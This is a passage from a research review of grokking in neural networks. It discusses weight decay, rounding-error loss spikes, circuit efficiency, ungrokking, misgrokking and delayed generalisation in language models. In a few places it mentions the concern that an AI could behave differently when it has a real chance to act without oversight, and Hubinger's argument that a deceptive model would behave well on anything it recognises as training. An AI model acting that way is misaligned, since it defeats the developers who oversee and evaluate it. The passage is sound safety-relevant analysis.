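Arithmetic networks, however, grok even with ordinary starting weights. The proposed explanation is that until a network finds a useful way to represent the numbers, it has to store answers for individual pairs, and addition modulo p has about p² of them. Once it has a useful representation, it only has to distinguish about p totals, which takes much smaller weights. Ordinary starting weights are therefore too large for the solution the network eventually finds. A poor representation also does more damage in arithmetic, where it leaves accuracy on unseen examples at chance, than in digit recognition, where accuracy might still be 95%.

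Weight size cannot be the full explanation, however. Bertolotti and Cazzola cite experiments by Satvik Golechha in which networks grokked even though regularisation pushed their weights to grow.

### Pope's second thoughts

These two papers helped change Pope's mind. In a 2023 review of research on grokking, Pope wrote that his first reaction had been far too excited, and that grokking was probably an unimportant side effect of how people had trained the networks. On this view, a well-designed network would generalise from the start. Grokking happens only when the settings are bad enough that the network memorises first, but include some weak regularisation that eventually corrects the mistake.

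Pope was responding partly to other people's interpretations of grokking, including a worry that training a model for too long might make it grok and break its alignment properties, which is close to W5. He thought the name encouraged such ideas by suggesting sudden understanding, and preferred something like "eventual recovery from overfitting". He also doubted that results from grokking would carry over to very capable AI, whose developers would presumably use good settings. Researchers have spent decades tuning networks for digit recognition and very little time tuning them for modular arithmetic, so he saw no reason to expect much of what is learned from one to apply to the other.

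Pope made an exception for the experiments by Murty and colleagues on turning statements into questions, because they examined which of several general rules a network learns. Pope was more interested in that question for realistic systems. Most grokking experiments instead compare memorising with a general rule, which are about as far apart in complexity as two solutions can be.

Nanda, who had helped to explain grokking, came to a similar view, calling it fragile and transitional in a later review of his own work. This fits what he and his colleagues had found earlier, that grokking depends on limited data and regularisation.

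Pope also reported that he could avoid grokking on modular arithmetic entirely by using no weight decay, a low learning rate, every training example at each step, and more precise arithmetic for the loss. But the network in these runs only memorised the training examples, and its loss on unseen examples never fell during 30,000 steps. It did generalise in that time when Pope trained it on random batches of 50 examples.

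Pope's runs and the constant-size runs in *Omnigrok* both "remove grokking", but they are evidence for different things. In *Omnigrok*, holding the weights at a constant size removed the delay, and the network still reached the general solution. Pope removed every source of regularisation, and his network kept the memorising solution, at least for the length of the run. If gradient descent favoured general solutions without regularisation, his network should have been moving toward one, so his result counts against the broadest version of H2.

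### Late change without weight decay

In 2022, Vimal Thilak and colleagues gave the name "slingshot mechanism" to the loss spikes that may explain Power and colleagues' million-step run. As Bertolotti and Cazzola describe it, the weights in the network's last layer stay about the same size for a while, then grow rapidly. The loss jumps, and the network moves to a different region of possible weights, often with better accuracy on unseen examples. In Thilak's experiments, runs without weight decay grokked only if they had such spikes.

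The spikes seem to come from rounding errors. A network turns its scores into probabilities with softmax, which exponentiates every score and divides each result by their total. Computers commonly store numbers in 32 bits, and at that precision, adding anything below about 0.0000001 to 1 gives exactly 1. If the right answer's score is ahead of all the others by more than about 16, rounding effectively removes the wrong answers from the total. The right answer then gets a probability of exactly 1 and a loss of exactly zero.

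*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) showed why networks drift into this state. Once a network gets every training example right, it can lower the loss just by scaling up all its scores. With two possible answers scored 2 and 1, the first gets a probability of 0.73. Doubling both scores raises that to 0.88, though the network has learned nothing new. After the network had memorised the training examples, the changes to its last layer's weights pointed very largely in the direction that scales up the scores. The scores kept growing until rounding errors removed the training signal for the right answers.

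This is enough to stop a network from generalising. Networks trained without weight decay on somewhat more of the addition table began to generalise, then stopped as the rounding errors set in. Calculating softmax in 64 bits let them get further. The researchers also removed the signal for the right answers at epoch 6,000 from a network that was generalising normally, and it stopped improving at that point.

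Rounding errors can apparently both stop late change and trigger it. Prieto and colleagues suggest an explanation, which they have not proved. Adam, the optimiser in most of these experiments, adjusts the size of each step according to how large recent gradients have been. If rounding turns many gradients into zeros, Adam may respond to the next nonzero gradient with a huge step, which starts the network changing again. Nanda's team had found that the spikes can disappear in 64-bit arithmetic, and this may be part of why Pope's more precise runs never generalised.

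This matters for W2, which attributes late change to training's progress toward whatever solution scores best. A spike caused by rounding raises the loss and moves the network more or less by accident. What happens next may still depend on which solutions training favours, but the move itself is not evidence that training was searching for a better one.

Prieto and colleagues then tested two remedies. The first replaces the exponential in softmax with a function that grows much more slowly, so the rounding errors do not build up. With it and no weight decay, networks grokked on modular addition, on a task on strings of 0s and 1s, and on a small set of handwritten digits. Their weights grew substantially throughout, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that shrinking weights cause grokking.

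The second remedy removes the part of each training step that would only scale the weights up or down. With it, a transformer learned subtraction modulo 113 without first memorising, and reached 100% accuracy on unseen examples within 400 steps. On modular addition, it beat the best weight decay setting the researchers found. Like the *Omnigrok* experiment, it stops the network from lowering its loss just by making its weights larger, and it removes the delay.

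The input format also matters. The usual format gives each of the 113 numbers its own input. When Prieto and colleagues instead gave each number a random code of 14 binary digits, memorising became harder, and accuracy on training and unseen sums rose together without regularisation.

They concluded that gradient descent leads to grokking by default unless rounding errors stop it. This would be good evidence for H2, but one of their own results limits it. With a squared-error loss, which doesn't push the network to keep enlarging its scores, networks with one hidden layer generalised without regularisation, but deeper ones did not. The remedies also did little to help on larger tasks. Changing softmax lowered accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, from 69.3% to 65.9%, and made a small language model noticeably worse. The second remedy left both results about the same. An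 adjustment that determines whether a network learns modular addition may therefore be irrelevant to ordinary training, much as Pope suspected.

### Changing the network and the data

The network's design also affects the delay. In *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026) trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113 and varied where they applied layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers passing through a network to a common average and spread. Applying it just before the layer of neurons sped up generalisation most, while applying it only to the inputs of the attention heads helped slightly. The researchers attribute the difference to a shortcut that neurons can use without normalisation, which is to fit training examples by relying on the size of their inputs.

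Every version in the main comparison ended with the same kind of wave-based solution that Nanda had found, whether it got there early or late. In a further test, the researchers normalised only the inputs that determine which tokens the attention heads attend to, and that network did not generalise within 10,000 epochs.

The same experiments complicate another popular explanation, that a network groks when it leaves a "lazy" phase and begins to learn new features. In the lazy phase, it stays close to its starting weights and fits the examples with the features it already has. Researchers had tested this explanation by multiplying a network's output by a constant to make it lazier, and adjusting the learning rate to compensate. With the optimiser Singh and colleagues used, that adjustment also changes the strength of weight decay. When they kept the learning rate fixed, larger multipliers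 led to earlier generalisation rather than later. The network's features also changed continuously through training, with no lazy phase. Their results cover only modular addition and one family of optimisers, but they show how easily researchers can attribute grokking to the wrong setting.

Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, argue that settings are a secondary cause. They kept the network, the settings and the size of the training set the same, and changed only which sums the training set contained. For addition modulo 97, they put each sum and its reverse, such as 3 + 8 and 8 + 3, either both in the training set or both among the unseen examples. In all ten runs, the network memorised the training sums but did not generalise. Loss spikes still appeared, so spikes are not enough to cause grokking. Grokking gradually came back as they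 reduced the share of pairs kept together to about 70%.

Their explanation is that a sum adds little information if the network has already seen its reverse. A random half of the table includes about three quarters of the distinct sums in at least one order, while their split includes only half. They conclude that grokking is a warning sign of too little data for the network's capacity, not evidence of a hidden ability. In their account, the data and the network's design determine whether grokking is possible, and the other settings determine whether it happens.

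The amount of information alone doesn't determine whether a network generalises, though. Nanda's network generalised after training on a random 30% of its table, which also covers only about half of the distinct sums. But it was a different network with a different modulus and different settings, and any of these differences could explain the different result.

Bertolotti and Cazzola's survey (June 2026) reviews eleven proposed explanations and concludes that none is sufficient. Several may operate at different stages of the same run. A network might first fit its examples lazily, then leave that solution because of weight decay or loss spikes. The survey identifies weight decay, the size of the starting weights and the share of data used for training as the main influences on the delay. It lists eight papers that found weight decay unnecessary for generalisation and three that found it necessary.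 One of the three is *Omnigrok*, although its molecule experiment produced a delay without weight decay.

Researchers have reported grokking on images, film reviews and simple reasoning about facts, though most studies still use arithmetic or similar puzzles. They have also found it in linear models and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method without layers of neurons. Prieto and colleagues cite work that found it without gradient-based training. Both H2 and W2 attribute grokking to gradient descent in particular, but these cases suggest that some of the delay has a more general cause.

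### What remains when the delay is gone

The evidence supports much of the deflationary view. Long delays are easy to avoid in the tasks researchers have studied, and producing them in ordinary tasks takes deliberate effort. This weakens the worried use of grokking more than the hopeful one. W1 is the claim that a network changes its method long after it appears to have converged, but a network that generalises from the start has no memorising solution to replace.

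Training often still favours the general solution after its settings are changed. Networks generalised sooner when researchers held the size of the weights constant, removed the scaling part of each step or moved the normalisation. But Pope's runs without regularisation show that this tendency depends on the whole training setup, including its accidental features, and can disappear when the setup changes.

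A phenomenon doesn't have to be common to show what training can do. Grokking shows that a network can score perfectly on its training examples for a long time while a different way of answering develops inside it. This is less likely in any given system because it requires particular settings, but developers would need to know whether their own settings could produce it.

Pope's expectation that advanced systems will have good settings is weakest for behaviour that developers cannot measure. Developers tune settings by watching a measure, usually performance on held-back examples, and can remove a delay that shows up in it. They have no such measure for how a model behaves in situations they cannot test, such as when it has a real chance to act without oversight. Settings that look excellent for the measured task could still allow a slow change in something nobody is measuring. Tian and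 colleagues' diagnosis supports this concern, because even an enormous training set may contain very few examples of the rare situations that matter most for safety.

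## 2023 to 2025: which solution wins when training continues

Training settings can create or remove the delay in grokking, but for safety it matters more which solution a network ends up with. The most developed theory of this for arithmetic networks is in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), by Varma, Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They used the existing idea that weight decay removes memorised answers to predict when a network would keep a general solution, lose it, or get only part of the way to one. Their theory replaces the random-search account that Shah had defended against Pope the year before.

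### Circuit efficiency

Nanda had described two opposing pressures after memorising, one toward more confident answers and the other toward smaller weights. Varma and colleagues reason that both act on every circuit, and that the balance is better for circuits that turn small weights into large scores. They call this property efficiency. One circuit is more efficient than another if it gives equally confident right answers with a smaller total size of weights. If two circuits both fit every training example, training therefore favours relying more on the efficient one and less on the other. Grokking then needs three conditions:

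- The network can fit its training examples with either a memorising circuit or a general one.
- The general circuit is more efficient.
- The general circuit develops more slowly.

To check that these conditions are enough, the researchers built a simulation with two fixed lookup tables in place of circuits. One table had the right answer to everything, while the other had right answers to the training examples and confident wrong answers to the rest. Gradient descent could adjust only how much each table contributed to the output. Each contribution was the product of two numbers, and a small starting value for one weakened the gradient on the other, so the researchers could make a table's contribution grow more slowly by lowering that starting value. Nanda had suggested that general circuits in real networks form slowly for much the same reason, because their parts are useful only together.

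When the general table was more efficient but slower, test loss fell late, as in grokking. When it was less efficient, test loss never fell. When both tables grew at the same speed, test loss fell along with training loss. In this model, therefore, efficiency determines whether test loss eventually falls, and speed affects only when it does.

### The critical dataset size

Varma and colleagues argue, much as Nanda does, that a general circuit is more efficient because it already gets new examples right, while a memorising circuit needs extra weight for nearly every example added to the training set. With only a handful of examples, though, memorising should be more efficient. There should then be some number of examples at which the two circuits are equally efficient, which they call the critical dataset size. They expect grokking above this size, but below it they expect the network to go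 on memorising however long it trains. For some tasks, even the full set of possible inputs might be smaller than the critical size.

"Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency" tested how the size of the training set affects the weights each solution needs, using addition modulo 113, the task Nanda had analysed. Networks trained on random answers could only memorise. Networks trained on large parts of the real addition table relied almost entirely on the general circuit, with over 95% of the size of their output scores coming from the waves used in the rotation method. To produce equally large scores, the memorising networks needed larger weights when they had more examples to store, while the general networks needed about the same weights whatever the size of the training set.

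This is more direct evidence than Nanda had that memorising becomes less efficient, but it probably overstates the effect for real sums, because a network trained on random answers can't use one stored answer for both a sum and its reverse. The results also varied a lot between random starts, and the most efficient memorising networks were more efficient than some of the generalising ones.

### Going back to memorising

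The theory predicts that a network that has already generalised will return to memorising if it continues training on fewer examples than the critical size. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. Removing examples should be enough to cause it, even if the new training set contains nothing new or misleading.

Researchers trained networks on the full addition table and then continued training on random subsets of between 390 and 1,494 sums. With the smallest subsets, the networks "ungrokked", with accuracy on the other sums falling from 100% to almost zero while accuracy on the subset stayed at 100%. With subsets of about 800 to 1,000 sums, some networks settled at around 70% accuracy on the rest of the table. Networks also ungrokked on many of the nine other arithmetic and permutation tasks the researchers tried.

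Changing the strength of weight decay made almost no difference to the size at which accuracy collapsed. The theory predicts this, since stronger weight decay penalises both circuits more without changing which one is more efficient. Nanda and colleagues' networks for addition modulo 53 generalised only with stronger weight decay, which seems to contradict the theory, but the runs with weaker weight decay may have been too short.

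Ungrokking is a clear case of a network losing good performance that had looked secure. It only partly supports those who cite grokking as a reason for worry, because the researchers had to change the training data to cause it. Developers make a similar change when they continue training a finished model on a small, specialised dataset. But the model would ungrok only if it could fit that dataset with smaller weights, and if training continued long enough for weight decay to favour that solution.

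### Stopping partway

Near the critical size, where the two circuits are about equally efficient, the theory allows training either to select one circuit or to keep a mixture and reach only middling test accuracy. Varma and colleagues call the second outcome semi-grokking, and they looked for it in 200 runs, with ten random starts for each of 20 training sets of between 1,500 and 2,050 sums. At least six runs clearly showed it, and one they highlighted finished with 83% accuracy on unseen sums.

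In many other runs, test accuracy stalled partway for a long time and then rose again. In one run with 1,532 sums, test accuracy rose to about 55% at around epoch 8 million and stayed there for 10 million epochs. Then the total size of the weights dropped suddenly and test accuracy rose to 100%. The researchers speculate that gradient descent had found a more efficient version of the general circuit. Test loss rose again at around epoch 32 million, and they do not know why.

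That run fits W2 well, since the network apparently went on replacing solutions with more efficient ones for millions of epochs. But another comparison from the same experiments counts against W2's claim that it does not matter what the network learned first. A network that had already generalised needed only 800 to 1,000 sums to keep test accuracy at around 70%, while one run from random weights needed about 2,000 to reach that level. In every comparison of the two kinds of start, the networks that began with the general circuit finished with a lower training loss, so the networks trained from scratch had settled on a worse solution than the best one available. Varma and colleagues concluded that the critical dataset size is an oversimplified concept, because the starting point and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds.

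They considered the theory's reliance on weight decay its biggest limitation, and suggested that gradient descent might have some other regularising effect that adds to that of weight decay. That may be true, but the current theory does not explain the later runs in which Prieto and colleagues saw grokking while the weights kept growing.

Varma and colleagues also doubted that the theory would carry over neatly to realistic tasks. A language model needs many circuits, for tasks such as spelling, grammar and arithmetic, and no single circuit fits all the training data, so their efficiencies are harder to compare. The theory also keeps Shah's earlier assumption that no useful circuits exist between memorising and the general rule.

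Varma and colleagues suggested one application outside arithmetic, to the networks that lost their early ability to copy labels when trained without weight decay, a penalty on large weights. They proposed that copying is a general algorithm, so with enough data it is more efficient and weight decay protects it. If they are right, circuit efficiency can preserve an early solution as well as remove one.

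### A shortcut that costs less than the intended rule

The definition of efficiency does not include what designers want. As a made-up example, suppose memorising takes 1 unit of weight per training example, the intended rule takes 40 units in total, and a shortcut that fits the same examples takes 10. If all three give equally confident answers, and training eventually finds the one that uses the least weight, the results are as follows.

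| Training examples | Memorising | Intended rule | Shortcut | Cheapest if there is no shortcut | Cheapest of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 40 | 10 | Memorising | Memorising |
| 20 | 20 | 40 | 10 | Memorising | Shortcut |
| 40 | 40 | 40 | 10 | Tie | Shortcut |
| 100 | 100 | 40 | 10 | Intended rule | Shortcut |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 40 | 10 | Intended rule | Shortcut |

Without the shortcut, as in modular addition, the critical dataset size is 40, and any larger training set leads to the intended rule. With the shortcut available, memorising stops being the most efficient solution at 10 examples, but the shortcut replaces it and the intended rule never takes over. The intended rule needs 30 more units than the shortcut, and more data of the same kind changes neither amount. The network would still appear to grok, because the shortcut works on unseen examples from the same source.

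Only examples on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer can change this. With even one, the shortcut no longer fits the data perfectly, but the network could keep it and memorise the exceptions, much as Power and colleagues' networks learned a general rule alongside wrong answers. Keeping the shortcut and memorising k exceptions takes 10 + k units, so the intended rule takes fewer only when there are more than 30 exceptions. The designers therefore need more than 1,500 examples if 2% are exceptions, and more than 300,000 if one in 10,000 is.

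The numbers are invented, and with different numbers the intended rule would win from the start. The example also assumes that the shortcut can be wrong on some training data. Hubinger's claim that deceptive models are simpler is harder to answer this way, because a deceptive model would behave well on every example it recognised as training.

Manning-Coe and colleagues ruled out an unwanted rule in a magnetism task, where networks judge whether a 16 × 16 grid of spins pointing up or down is ordered. A network can do this using the magnetisation, which measures how far one direction outnumbers the other, or the energy, which depends on how many neighbouring spins point in opposite directions. Networks in earlier work had learned a mixture of the two. To get networks that relied on energy, Manning-Coe and colleagues included ordered grids with unusually low magnetisation, which a rule based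 on magnetisation would misclassify, and used a network better suited to detecting boundaries between spins. Every neuron in its last layer then followed the energy almost perfectly. Because they changed the data and the network together, the result does not show how much the examples did alone. Designers can also choose such examples only if they already know which shortcut to exclude.

### When the simpler solution fits worse

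In the made-up example, the shortcut fits the training data perfectly. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, argue that a simple solution may win even when it fits less well. They imagine designers writing thousands of pages of specifications, so complete that only the intended behaviour fits them exactly. A model might still learn a simpler behaviour that complies in most cases but ignores many of the special ones.

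Their argument uses singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed. Bayesian statistics assigns a probability to every possible setting of a network's weights, given the training data. Suppose a simple solution has an average loss that is L higher than that of an accurate but more complex one. Let C be the difference in complexity between them. With n training examples, and leaving out smaller terms,

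ln(probability of the simple solution ÷ probability of the accurate one) ≈ C ln n − L n

The first term favours the simple solution, while the second favours the accurate one and grows much faster with more data. The simple solution is therefore more probable as long as n/ln n is less than C/L. With invented values of 50 for C and 0.01 for L, the simple solution would be more probable up to about 54,500 examples.

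Complexity, in the technical sense used here, is low if many nearby settings of the weights work almost as well, so that the solution lies in a broad, flat region. A broad region contains more possible networks than a narrow one, so it can have a higher total probability even if each network fits slightly worse.

In this argument, the designers eventually get what they specified if they collect enough data, whereas in the made-up example they may never get it without the right exceptions. If this argument is correct, W4 is stronger than the worried use of grokking needs, because an unintended solution could win even with a lower score than the intended one. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues add that developers may make matters worse when they compress a model to run on a phone or a robot, since this also gives up some accuracy for simplicity.

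The main weakness is that the theory describes Bayesian probabilities, whereas developers train networks with gradient descent, which does not necessarily find the most probable solution. To support the link between the theory and gradient descent, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment by Carroll and colleagues, who trained transformers to work out a linear relationship from examples in the input. The networks first approached a general solution, then moved to a more complex, memorising one. Longer training therefore shifted the balance from simplicity toward accuracy, much as more data does in the theory.

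This is the reverse of what happens in grokking, where the memorising solution already fits the training data almost perfectly, so further training mostly reduces the size of the weights. In Carroll and colleagues' experiment, the network could still improve its fit by memorising. Whether later training favours a general rule may therefore depend on how much the network can still reduce its loss by storing individual examples.

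### Late falls in test accuracy

The same late preference can also help on one dataset and hurt on another. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, proved that networks with very large starting weights and slight weight decay go through two phases. In the first, a kind of lazy phase, the network relies on the features it started with, because its weights are so large that a tiny change in their direction is enough to fit the training data. Weight decay shrinks all the weights in proportion until such small changes are no longer enough. The network then moves toward a solution that fits the data with the smallest possible weights.

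The wait before this change depends on the starting size and the weight decay in much the same way as in *Omnigrok*. Lyu and colleagues proved that the change becomes sharp, relative to that wait, as the starting weights grow. But they point out a problem with the idea that networks generalise when their weights shrink to a good size. In many common networks, doubling all the weights multiplies every score by the same number, so the network gives the same answers. The size of the weights alone therefore cannot make such a network accurate, and the way training changes their direction must matter too.

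A simple classifier that adds up its inputs, each multiplied by an effective weight, illustrates the two phases. It tends to rely on many inputs in the early phase and on a few in the late phase. In one experiment, only three of the 100,000 inputs determined the right answer. The classifier quickly fitted its 256 training examples but failed on unseen ones, and much later it reached 100% test accuracy.

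In another experiment, the right answer depended on a combination of all the inputs, and a wide gap separated the two classes. The early solution suited this task, so the classifier soon learned from only 32 training examples to classify both those and unseen examples with 100% accuracy. After much more training, its accuracy on unseen examples fell suddenly to nearly 50%, no better than guessing. Lyu and colleagues call this drop "misgrokking".

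The proof covers the change from one kind of solution to the other, but only the experiment shows the fall in accuracy. For that change, the proof shows that the weights come to satisfy conditions the smallest-weight solution must meet, not that they always reach that solution. The experiment is still a clear counterexample to the general form of H2. Weight decay favoured small weights in both cases, but this led to a general solution only when the right answer depended on a few inputs.

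Test accuracy can also fall late in training without weight decay. In *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, Prakash and Martin (2025) trained a small network on 1,000 handwritten digits for 10 million steps, with starting weights eight times the usual size. Test accuracy peaked at around 1 million steps, then dropped to about 50%, while training accuracy stayed perfect. Unlike in ungrokking, the training set stayed the same. With a weight decay of 0.01, test accuracy dipped slightly after its peak and then held steady. The network was trained with a squared-error loss, which does not use softmax, so the softmax rounding errors that Prieto and colleagues found cannot be the cause of the drop.

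A follow-up, *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (Prakash and Martin, 2026), added a transformer trained on modular addition. The transformer's test accuracy averaged 97% at its peak and later fell to 68%. The paper overstates the result by describing both networks as falling back to chance, since guessing would give about 10% accuracy on the digits and less than 1% on addition modulo 113.

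By the end of training, a few weights in the network trained on digits had become extremely large. One in the first layer was about −14.8, while most were close to zero. At peak accuracy, that layer had responded most strongly to a smooth ring of pixels, but the pattern later came to resemble an 8. Prakash and Martin interpret this as the network memorising typical training images. It would then be memorising again, but in a different way from at the start of training.

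They also propose detecting the collapse without test data. They shuffle all the weights in a layer and check whether the result still contains a pattern too strong to be random, which they call a correlation trap. This would be useful for behaviour that developers cannot test. However, traps also appeared in the run with weight decay, where accuracy hardly fell. The two papers also give conflicting counts of traps at peak accuracy, with one in each of the two layers examined in the 2025 paper and none in the 2026 paper.

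In modular addition, continued training appears to have damaged the general solution without replacing it with a better one. The same three pairs of frequencies dominated the network's representation of the numbers before, during and after its best performance, but the share of the strongest one fell from about 22% at the peak to about 2% as many other frequencies grew. The part of the scores that came from rotation also grew, so the general method was apparently still operating while something else interfered with it. Prakash and Martin call the collapse catastrophic forgetting, and neither paper identifies a training advantage that would have driven it.

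### Choosing between rules that pass ordinary tests

Designers could notice all these late falls by testing the network on held-out examples. A change from one general rule to another is harder to notice, because both rules can pass that test. In the closest experiments to this, by Murty and colleagues, networks first followed a rule based on word order and later one based on grammatical structure. The tasks were turning statements into questions, changing verbs to fit a new tense, and closing nested brackets. In the tense task, average accuracy on sentences where the two rules give different answers rose from below 50% at the usual stopping point to just under 80% with further training.

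Circuit efficiency does not explain this change very well, because weight size did not distinguish the intermediate depths that succeeded from the others. A better predictor was how closely the network's processing of a sentence resembled a tree that combines words into phrases and phrases into larger phrases. This resemblance was strongest at the most successful depth. But networks that never learned to use the structural rule also developed trees close to those of English grammar, so having the right structure was not enough. Qin and colleagues emphasize the training data more than the network's design.

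A network's design can also determine which of several correct algorithms it learns. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, changing a transformer's width or the strength of its attention caused abrupt switches between the rotation method and the alternative that averages positions on the circle. Some networks ran several imperfect copies of the averaging method in parallel, and others learned more complicated methods. These differences do no harm in modular addition, since all of these methods are ways of computing the same table. On a task where some situations go untested, a small design change could change what the model does in those situations.

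The timing of generalisation seems to matter less. Manning-Coe and colleagues compared networks that had grokked with networks that had learned steadily. The networks had the same data, design and regularisation, and differed only in the size of their starting weights. In the magnetism task, both kinds relied on energy. In modular addition, both learned waves, with most neurons handling a single frequency. A measure of how strongly neurons concentrated on particular waves averaged 0.43 in the grokked networks and 0.53 in the others. A neuron that uses the sine and cosine of one frequency would be expected to score about 0.5.

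The networks differed more in how compactly they stored what they had learned. Manning-Coe and colleagues deleted the smallest weights and measured how much accuracy remained. In modular addition, when networks that learned steadily had small starting weights and stronger weight decay, the researchers could delete 95% of the weights and lose only 5% of the accuracy, about five times the compression they achieved in grokked networks. In these extreme cases the wave pattern was breaking down, and slightly stronger weight decay stopped the networks from learning at all. The advantage disappeared when the researchers increased the number of examples per training batch from 64 to 200, and they found no similar advantage in the magnetism task.

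Grokking therefore did not lead to the most compact network available, even though explanations of it usually involve the network moving to a more compact solution. Manning-Coe and colleagues also found no relationship between how far they could compress a network and its local learning coefficient, the measure of complexity in Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues' argument. If two measures of simplicity can rank networks differently when all of them have learned modular addition, a prediction that training will find the simplest solution depends heavily on the measure used.

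## 2024 to 2026: long training of language models and reinforcement learners

Nearly all the networks in these experiments were small and learned a single task. H3 and W3 both depend on the assumption that something similar happens in large networks on realistic tasks. Since 2024, several groups have produced evidence on this. Some groups trained transformers on facts instead of arithmetic, or looked for delayed learning in the pretraining of a language model. Others measured how a large model's behaviour changed during reinforcement learning, where loophole solutions are already a practical problem.

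### Combining stored facts

Language models often know two facts but fail to combine them unless they write out the steps. For example, a model may know that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964, but be unable to say directly when Barack's wife was born. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, found that transformers can learn to combine facts internally, but that they learn to do so robustly only through grokking.

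To control the training data, the researchers invented a world of 2,000 entities, each with 20 relations to others, which made 40,000 single facts. They trained the network on all of these and on a sample of the two-step facts that follow from 95% of them. The remaining 5% appeared in training only as single facts. The researchers could then test the network both on new combinations of facts from the 95% and on combinations of facts from the 5%.

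In the main run, an eight-layer transformer got over 99% of its training facts right within about 14,000 steps. Up to then, its accuracy on new combinations of the 95% had not passed 9.2%. It approached perfect accuracy on them only after about 50 times as many steps, or more than 1,000 passes through the training set. On combinations of the other 5%, its accuracy did not improve even after 2 million steps.

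The researchers found the reason by replacing parts of the network's internal activity and checking whether its answer changed. After grokking, the lower layers look up the first fact and pass on the entity that links the two, such as Michelle. The upper layers then look up the second fact. They cannot retrieve facts stored in the lower layers, so they need their own copy of every fact they use. If a fact never appeared as a second step in training, storing a second copy of it would not have reduced the training loss.

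Circuit efficiency explains both the change and where it stopped. The main run had 7.2 two-step facts for each single fact in the 95%, so a memorising circuit had to store about 314,000 facts in all. The general circuit needed at most two copies of the 40,000 single facts. A second copy of the unused facts would have taken more weight without lowering the training loss.

H4 therefore fails in this experiment. The network learned a rule that works on new examples from the same source. Its designers wanted a rule that works on any facts the network knows, and further training brought it no closer to that. Grokking did produce the wider rule on a second task, comparing an attribute of two entities. A comparison doesn't use one fact to find the other, so a network can look up both in the same layers. Whether the network learned the intended rule seems to have depended on how well the task suited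 its design.

The delay shrank as the share of two-step facts grew. With 18 two-step facts for each single fact, the network reached 96.7% on new combinations before its training accuracy had levelled off. Adding entities while keeping the ratio fixed did not have this effect. Wang and colleagues concluded that the distribution of the training data is what matters, and that the earlier idea of a critical dataset size needs correcting. The two findings are compatible, because new entities bring facts that both circuits must store, whereas extra sums in modular addition increase only what the memorising circuit must store.

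They also reported that a grokked transformer was almost perfect on a harder reasoning task where GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, leading models at the time, failed badly. But the grokked network had memorized a small artificial world over a very long training run. The result bears only indirectly on H3 and W3, because a language model sees most of its training text about once.

### Pretraining on text seen once

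When data hardly repeat, it is not obvious how to define a delay between fitting and generalising. In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) proposed a way to measure one. They studied ten evenly spaced checkpoints of OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion weights. Each of its layers contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and each piece of text passes through only a few of them.

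They counted a passage as memorised from step t\* if, at every checkpoint from then on, the model's loss on it was below a small threshold ε and within a small distance δ of its final value. To measure generalisation, they briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions and tested it on benchmark questions in mathematics, code, common sense and specialised subjects. They then grouped passages by when the model memorised them and questions by when it began to get them consistently right, and matched groups with similar content.

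OLMoE memorised different passages at different times and had no single moment of grokking. Its benchmark scores began to rise steadily only after it had memorised many passages, and it had to memorise far more in mathematics and code than in the other two areas. In the matched groups, accuracy on the questions jumped well after the loss on the passages had levelled off, and the delay was longer for passages the model had memorised later. Li and colleagues call this local grokking.

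The comparison with arithmetic is weak, though. A passage can count as memorised before the model has trained on it if the model has learned enough from other text to predict it well. The researchers acknowledge that earlier work might have called this generalisation. The model also keeps receiving new text, so a later improvement in mathematics could come from that text rather than from a reorganisation of what the model had already learned. The questions were also grouped by when the model began to get them right, which accounts for some of the sharpness of each jump.

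The measurements inside the model are more informative. Li and colleagues traced each memorised passage's route through the experts and counted how many changes would turn one passage's route into another's. This number fell as training went on, even though the loss on those passages had levelled off. The choices of experts in successive layers also became more consistent. This is evidence for a mild version of W3, because the model went on changing how it processed text that it already predicted well.

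Both measures correlated strongly with benchmark results. Unlike Nanda's excluded loss, they can be computed without knowing the finished circuit, so developers could use them during training. But they show only that the model increasingly uses the same machinery for different passages. An unwanted rule that applied to many passages could produce the same pattern.

### Gwern's proposal to cause grokking on purpose

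Developers usually train language models on as much text as they can get. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2026), the essayist Gwern proposed instead training models with trillions of weights on small, varied and heavily filtered datasets, with strong regularisation and a very high learning rate. The high learning rate produces large steps, which are meant to "catapult" the network into a region of possible weights where it generalises much as people do. The network would perform badly until the end of training and remember little of its data.

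Unlike Power and colleagues' million-step run, Gwern's plan tries to cause grokking in relatively few steps. It uses a learning rate that repeatedly rises and falls, and relies on a large network and large updates to avoid a long wait.

The case for trying this rests mostly on differences between people and neural networks that Gwern thinks have a common cause. Language models need far more text than a child does. They can memorise whole pages after training on them once, which hardly any person can do, but make blatant mistakes that people would not. Small, deliberate changes to an input still fool neural networks after more than a decade of attempted fixes, and are much less effective on people. By a very loose estimate, the brain has the equivalent of 100 trillion weights, compared with about 0.1 trillion in GPT-3.

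Gwern explains these differences by a trade-off between two kinds of error. Variance is error from depending too much on the particular examples in the training set, while bias is error from systematically missing the real pattern. On this hypothesis, language models keep variance low by training on huge amounts of data, while brains keep bias low by being far larger than their data seem to require. Gwern also considers rival explanations, including that people receive a huge amount of data through their senses, but replies to this one that blind and deaf people often have normal fluid intelligence.

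Gwern makes the ambitious claim that a catapulted model should be immune to adversarial attacks, and thinks true generalisation would provide a foundation for models that are "aligned & safe for the right reasons". This is close to H5, but involves a much more drastic change to training.

One objection is that the argument explains known puzzles, but its predictions have not yet been tested. Gwern calls the proposal speculative and suggests testing it on arithmetic and on classifying small images. The evidence from small networks is mixed. When Lieberum and Pope raised the learning rate partway through training, they often destroyed what the network had learned. If Pope was right that grokking is an artefact of poor settings, a well-tuned network would also gain little from it.

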